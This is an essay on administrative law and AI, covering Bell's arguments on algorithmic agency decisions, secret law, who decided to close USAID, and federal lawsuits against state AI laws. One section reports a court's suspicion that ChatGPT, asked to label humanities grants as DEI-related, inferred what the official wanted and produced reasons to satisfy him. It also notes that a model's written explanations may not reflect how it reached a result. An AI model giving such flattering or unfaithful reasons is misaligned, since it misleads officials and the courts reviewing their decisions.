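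### Do reasons written by a language model help?

Bell was writing about algorithms that produce a score or a category. An agency could now ask a language model to assess a disability claim and write a decision that cites the medical evidence. This answers part of his objection, because a court applying the substantial evidence test asks whether the record supports the result, and a judge can check the cited evidence without knowing how the model works.

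The model's explanation is less help with *Allentown Mack*, because it is more generated text, and nothing about how these models work guarantees that it describes the computation behind the result. A model could give too little weight to claimants' own accounts of their pain in ten thousand cases and still write a sensible decision in every one. Nobody would notice by reading the decisions one at a time. The agency could find out by rerunning the same files with only that testimony altered and checking whether the results changed. This test would be better evidence of the standard the model applies than the model's own explanations.

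A federal court has since examined a government decision that used AI-written reasons. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled that the government acted unlawfully when it canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025. Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, had submitted short grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, totaling under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

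ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" exhibit. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because the project would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government canceled because it had labeled them as DEI. The government could not point to one case in which Fox disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the termination letters, did not know anyone had used ChatGPT and later testified that some of its reasons made no sense.

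The written reasons were useful because the judge could read them and see how bad they were. A list of yes answers would have revealed much less. But she saw the reasons only because the plaintiffs fought for the records. The termination letters referred to the agency's priorities and the President's agenda. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI, and produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered a fuller search. The gap between the letters and the spreadsheets resembles the one the company alleged in *Allentown Mack*, and it came from officials' choices, not from ChatGPT. Fox had already been sorting grants by keywords such as "tribal" and "equality," under headings that included "Craziest Grants."

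It is also unclear whether ChatGPT's stated reasons had much to do with its answers. McMahon suspected that it had inferred what Fox wanted and generated reasons that would satisfy him. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it matters legally because the Supreme Court's 2019 census decision, which she cites, requires agencies to give "genuine justifications" and not contrived ones. An official can probably make a model's reasons genuine by studying the file and independently agreeing with the draft, but can't do so by copying the draft into a spreadsheet.

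The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument." But her judgment rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority over the grants, so it does not settle whether an agency can satisfy arbitrary-and-capricious review with reasons a model wrote. The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

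## Who should answer for government decisions, and who should set AI policy?

Agencies answer to outsiders besides judges. Congress can cut an agency's budget or rewrite its statute, the White House reviews its major rules, and few agencies do well for long without some public support. Bell argues in his 2021 article that an opaque algorithm makes an agency harder to defend to all of them.

Suppose a woman complains to her member of Congress that Social Security refused her disability benefits but paid a neighbor with the same back injury. Under the current grid, the agency might answer that the neighbor is 56 and she is 48. If an algorithm weighed hundreds of facts instead, the agency might be able to say only that the two files got different scores. Bell expects elected officials and their staff to see such distinctions as arbitrary, and the public to be even less forgiving.

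Bell also points out that an agency's head may not know exactly what policy the algorithm applies, which is a problem for a congressional committee that wants to question them about it. But the head of an agency with thousands of line officials doesn't know exactly what policy those officials apply either, and can't rerun their decisions with one fact changed, as is possible with an algorithm. Opacity therefore seems to reduce an agency's ability to explain its decisions more than its leaders' ability to control them.

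### Secret law and evasion

An agency could publish its criteria, but publishing enforcement criteria may help people break the law without getting caught. Bell notes that courts have long faced this problem in FOIA cases. They object to "secret law," criteria that an agency applies but does not disclose, but they also don't want disclosure to help violators avoid detection.

One of Bell's worries about disclosure is that a published audit threshold would in effect replace the law. If the tax authorities announced that they audit everyone who deducts more than 20% of their income for charitable gifts, some people would stop inflating their deductions, but others would inflate them to 19%.

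It is hard to predict whether evasion or compliance will be more common. In *Dirksen*, a 1986 case, a federal appeals court let the government keep its guidelines for reviewing Medicare claims secret. The dissenting judge objected that the majority had made the risk of evasion "indistinguishable from the prospect of enhanced compliance." In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected the exemption used in *Dirksen*, but FOIA still lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could help people get around the law.

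Machine learning probably makes this trade-off worse. A human-written guideline often describes something close to the violation, such as billing twice for one visit, so a doctor has to stop cheating to avoid triggering it. A model might rely on something harmless that correlates with cheating, such as submitting claims late at night. A cheat who learns this can submit the same false claims in the morning. The agency then has more reason to keep the model secret, but honest doctors who work late have more reason to want it disclosed. Bell adds that disclosure could help rich and sophisticated firms more than others because these algorithms are complex.

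All of this concerns choosing whom to investigate. The case for secrecy is much weaker for benefits and licenses, where applicants need to know what they have to prove.

An agency may also keep an algorithm secret because a contractor owns it. Bell thinks FOIA probably allows this, and that the government may feel compelled to do it. He cites the Supreme Court's 2019 *Argus Leader* decision, which widened FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. Many courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement and protected information that a business normally keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. A contractor that guards its code would have little trouble meeting this test. An agency can best avoid the problem by insisting on the right to disclose before it signs the contract.

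Bell has since worked on disclosure more generally with four other law professors, including Cary Coglianese, his opponent in the trucking dispute. Their *Enhancing Public Access to Agency Law* (2024) describes a year-long study for ACUS that recommended seventeen changes to federal statutes. The changes concern, among other things, which legal materials agencies must publish without a request and how they should publish them. Their longer article, *Improving the Affirmative Disclosure of Agency Legal Materials* (2024), argues that agencies should put all their legal materials online and that people must realistically be able to find and use them. An agency using an opaque model would have trouble meeting the second requirement even if it posted all of the model's code.

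The government's oversight of AI companies has also drawn complaints about secret law. In September 2026 a nonprofit watchdog sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

### Who decided to close USAID?

Sometimes outsiders can't find out who made a government decision. Bell wrote about such a case in *Deposing the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a *Notice & Comment* post about people rather than AI. In February 2025 Elon Musk, a temporary government employee leading DOGE, announced, "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper." USAID was the US foreign aid agency. Congress had recognized it by statute, and a Senate-confirmed official was supposed to lead it.

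Plaintiffs sued, arguing that Musk and others had used powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. Musk responded that other people had made the official decisions. The plaintiffs then asked to question him and two former USAID officials, Peter Marocco and Jeremy Lewin, under oath.

Courts usually protect high-ranking officials from such questioning, but on February 4, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang allowed it. He doubted that the three men had ranked high enough for this protection. He also noted that the plaintiffs wanted to know who had made which decisions and when, and had said they would not ask about the officials' reasoning. Chuang had already ordered the government to produce documents showing who authorized the main steps. It produced none, so he inferred that officials had given the key orders orally, which left only the testimony of people who were present.

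Bell sees a benefit in bureaucratic routines because they normally leave a record of who decided, when and why. Congress, courts and voters need that record to hold anyone responsible. Officials' protection from questioning about their decisions also depends on those routines. When the Supreme Court told judges in 1971 to avoid asking officials about their thinking, it assumed that agencies would ordinarily have written findings from the time of the decision. Bell argues that officials who leave no such record have a weaker claim to the protection, though he acknowledges that Chuang's ruling was much narrower than his argument.

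Records can also mislead. In the 2019 census case, which Bell cites, the Commerce Secretary relied on the Justice Department's written request for a citizenship question, but he had secretly pressed the department to make it. Routine paperwork makes it easier to find the responsible person, but someone may still have to check whether the stated reason is true.

In a note, Bell traces the post's title phrase to Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that agencies may play "the sorcerer's apprentice but not the sorcerer himself."

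### The plan to challenge state AI laws

In November 2025 the press obtained a draft executive order that would have directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Officials had reportedly stopped work on it by the time Bell wrote *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a three-part series for *Notice & Comment*. He asked whether a President may use lawsuits to achieve a national policy that Congress has not passed.

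Congress had recently rejected something very similar. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and the Senate's version tied it to federal money for broadband. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators probably opposed it than voted to remove it, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for a moratorium, voted for removal once it was clearly going to fail.

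The draft order relied partly on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has not passed a law on the subject. Most importantly, a state generally may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. A law that imposed heavy duties on AI developers but exempted local ones would probably be unconstitutional.

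Courts can sometimes strike down state laws that treat everyone alike, for example because the states' rules conflict. In 1945 the Supreme Court rejected Arizona's limit on train length because a railroad had to break up its trains at the border or run short ones in other states too. The draft order contained a similar complaint that companies must follow the strictest state's AI rules everywhere.

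The other ground is the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although the company already had a packing plant nearby in California. The Court said that a nondiscriminatory law survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona lost because the order would have required the company to build a new plant, mainly to promote the reputation of Arizona growers.

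This test would be much harder to apply to an AI safety law. Suppose a state requires developers to publish plans for preventing disasters. A judge would have to weigh the cost of writing and following those plans against a small, disputed reduction in the chance of a disaster.

The Supreme Court showed its dislike of such comparisons in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, wherever the farm was. Californians buy about 13% of the country's pork, and producers can't easily separate the pigs whose meat will be sold in California, so the law affected farms nationwide. The Court held that effects outside the state were not enough to make the law unconstitutional.

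The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Three thought judges could not legitimately weigh producers' costs against the moral benefits to Californians. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought judges could still apply the test, but that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for himself and the other three justices, said judges sometimes have to weigh things that have no common measure. The test therefore survived, although the pork producers lost.

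### Bell's case for dismissing the lawsuits

Bell doesn't object to the Justice Department suing over discriminatory state laws. In the second *Notice & Comment* post, he explains that the Supreme Court set the rule against discrimination as a default and that Congress has implicitly accepted it, so enforcing the rule doesn't take a decision away from Congress.

Bell thinks nondiscriminatory state laws are different because someone has to choose between national uniformity and the states' reasons for regulating. The Constitution gives that choice to Congress. A President who wants the laws gone should have to persuade Congress to act, which Bell thinks is easier than persuading it to regulate AI. Members could bar the states from regulating AI for a few years without agreeing on how to regulate it themselves. He concedes that they might still deadlock over exceptions to the ban.

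Bell has two main worries about letting the President go to court instead. The first is that judges will defer to a President's view of the national interest as they never would to a company's. The *Pike* test is supposed to favor the state, and Bell expects this deference to make it favor the President.

His second worry is that a Justice Department win would leave the states having to overcome the inertia of Congress. A state could regain its power only if Congress passed a law permitting the regulation. The President could veto the bill, and just over a third of either chamber could sustain the veto. A President without the votes to pass a moratorium could therefore get much the same result with enough votes to sustain a veto.

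Bell's worry about judicial deference is stronger than his worry that a losing state would need help from Congress. Courts would defer because the President is the plaintiff, whereas a state that lost to a private company would also need Congress's help. But Bell's claim that this deference will "inevitably" tip the balance seems too strong, since courts often rule against Presidents who invoke the national interest.

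Bell supports the argument with two cases. In the Steel Seizure case (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the nation's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his concurrence that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had declined to authorize such seizures and had set up other procedures for labor disputes. Bell sees the 99–1 vote as a similar sign of disapproval, although he admits that one chamber's vote carries less weight than a statute.

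In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Nixon administration asked courts to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had twice refused to give the President this power, and that the Constitution did not provide for "government by injunction." Bell thinks courts should likewise wait for Congress to authorize suits against nondiscriminatory state laws.

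Neither case fits very well. Truman took control of the mills himself, while a President who sues a state gets nothing unless a judge agrees. Nixon's lawyers wanted to prohibit something no statute had made illegal, but here the Justice Department would rely on an existing constitutional doctrine. Bell also notes that courts are especially suspicious of government attempts to prevent publication. Still, the cases support his more general point that asking a court is no substitute for asking Congress.

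### Why could a company still sue?

A judge who agreed with Bell would still need a legal ground for dismissing the case. In the third *Notice & Comment* post, he proposes using the political question doctrine, under which courts refuse to decide issues that belong to Congress or the President. Two of the usual signs of such an issue are that the Constitution assigns it to another branch and that judges have no workable standard for resolving it. Bell argues that both are present, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce and the justices doubt they can apply *Pike*.

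Bell admits that his argument faces a difficulty, because private companies regularly bring the same claims and courts normally can't decide a political question, whoever is suing. To bar particular plaintiffs, courts usually use other doctrines, such as standing, which requires the plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. Bell replies that the political question doctrine exists to protect the separation of powers, and that only the President's lawsuit threatens to cut Congress out.

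This is the weakest part of his argument. If judges can't balance a safety law against its costs when the Attorney General sues, they can't do it when an AI company sues either. The Constitution also assigns commerce to Congress in both cases. Applied consistently, Bell's two signs would end all *Pike* claims, which he does not propose. He would do better to argue that the Attorney General needs a statute authorizing the suit, as his reading of the Pentagon Papers case suggests. That would explain why it matters who sues. It would also fit his view that Congress could probably authorize such suits, although he wonders whether this might give the President too much power to make law by choosing which states to sue.

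That version has its own obstacle in *In re Debs* (1895), which a government lawyer would surely cite. In that case, the Supreme Court let the federal government obtain an injunction against a railroad strike, partly because the government was responsible for interstate commerce, without requiring a statute that specifically authorized the suit.

The policy case for federal lawsuits is also stronger than Bell allows. A start-up may be unable to afford a suit against a large state, or may not want to anger its regulators. Congress doesn't routinely review state laws, so a harmful one can stay in force for years. And if the strictest state effectively sets the rules for everyone, people elsewhere have to live with choices made by legislators they can't vote out. Bell can answer that these people have representatives in Congress, but that helps them little if Congress does nothing.

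It is less clear that the suits would succeed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce without providing much safety. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, replies that weighing those burdens against safety is a policy judgment, which state legislators have already made in favor of the laws. He expects the best-known state safety laws to survive. If he is right, the government would probably still lose under Bell's proposal, but for a different reason.

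Bell also considers an argument that does not rely on the commerce clause. The draft order suggested that the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive practices might already override state laws that make AI models alter truthful output. Bell thinks courts should hesitate to read a general consumer protection statute that way, because an issue this important should require clear language from Congress and because the agency's own reading carries less weight after *Loper Bright*.

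### What the Justice Department has done since

President Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Interference with interstate commerce is the first possible ground it lists for those challenges. The order does not cancel any state law. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in a memo on January 9, 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

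The Justice Department made its first move in court against Colorado, whose law against "algorithmic discrimination" was the only one the order singled out. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the case on April 24. It claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. Bell's argument doesn't apply to that claim. When Axios asked whether the task force was behind the move, the department did not say, according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The court then paused enforcement, and by July Colorado had repealed the law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

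In August the department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota law that bans tools for making realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view of a lawsuit without becoming a party. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited the executive order and complained that the law would cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

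Minnesota says it passed the law partly to fight child sexual abuse material. The order's exemption for child safety laws applies only to the legislation that the White House was to propose to Congress. Bullock had pointed out in December that it did not bind the task force.

xAI's own claim in Minnesota is about free speech, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. The trial judge refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because the company had waited too long to sue, and did not assess whether the claim was likely to succeed. On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold for now, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

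No court appears to have ruled on Bell's argument. Both cases also show how easily the government could get around it. A company with an ordinary injury can sue, and the department can then add the President's view of the national interest. Dismissing the government as a plaintiff would not keep that view out of a *Pike* case, so judges who share Bell's worry about deference would have to avoid deferring to it when they weigh the burdens and benefits.

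In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House tried the route that Bell prefers.

A draft House bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
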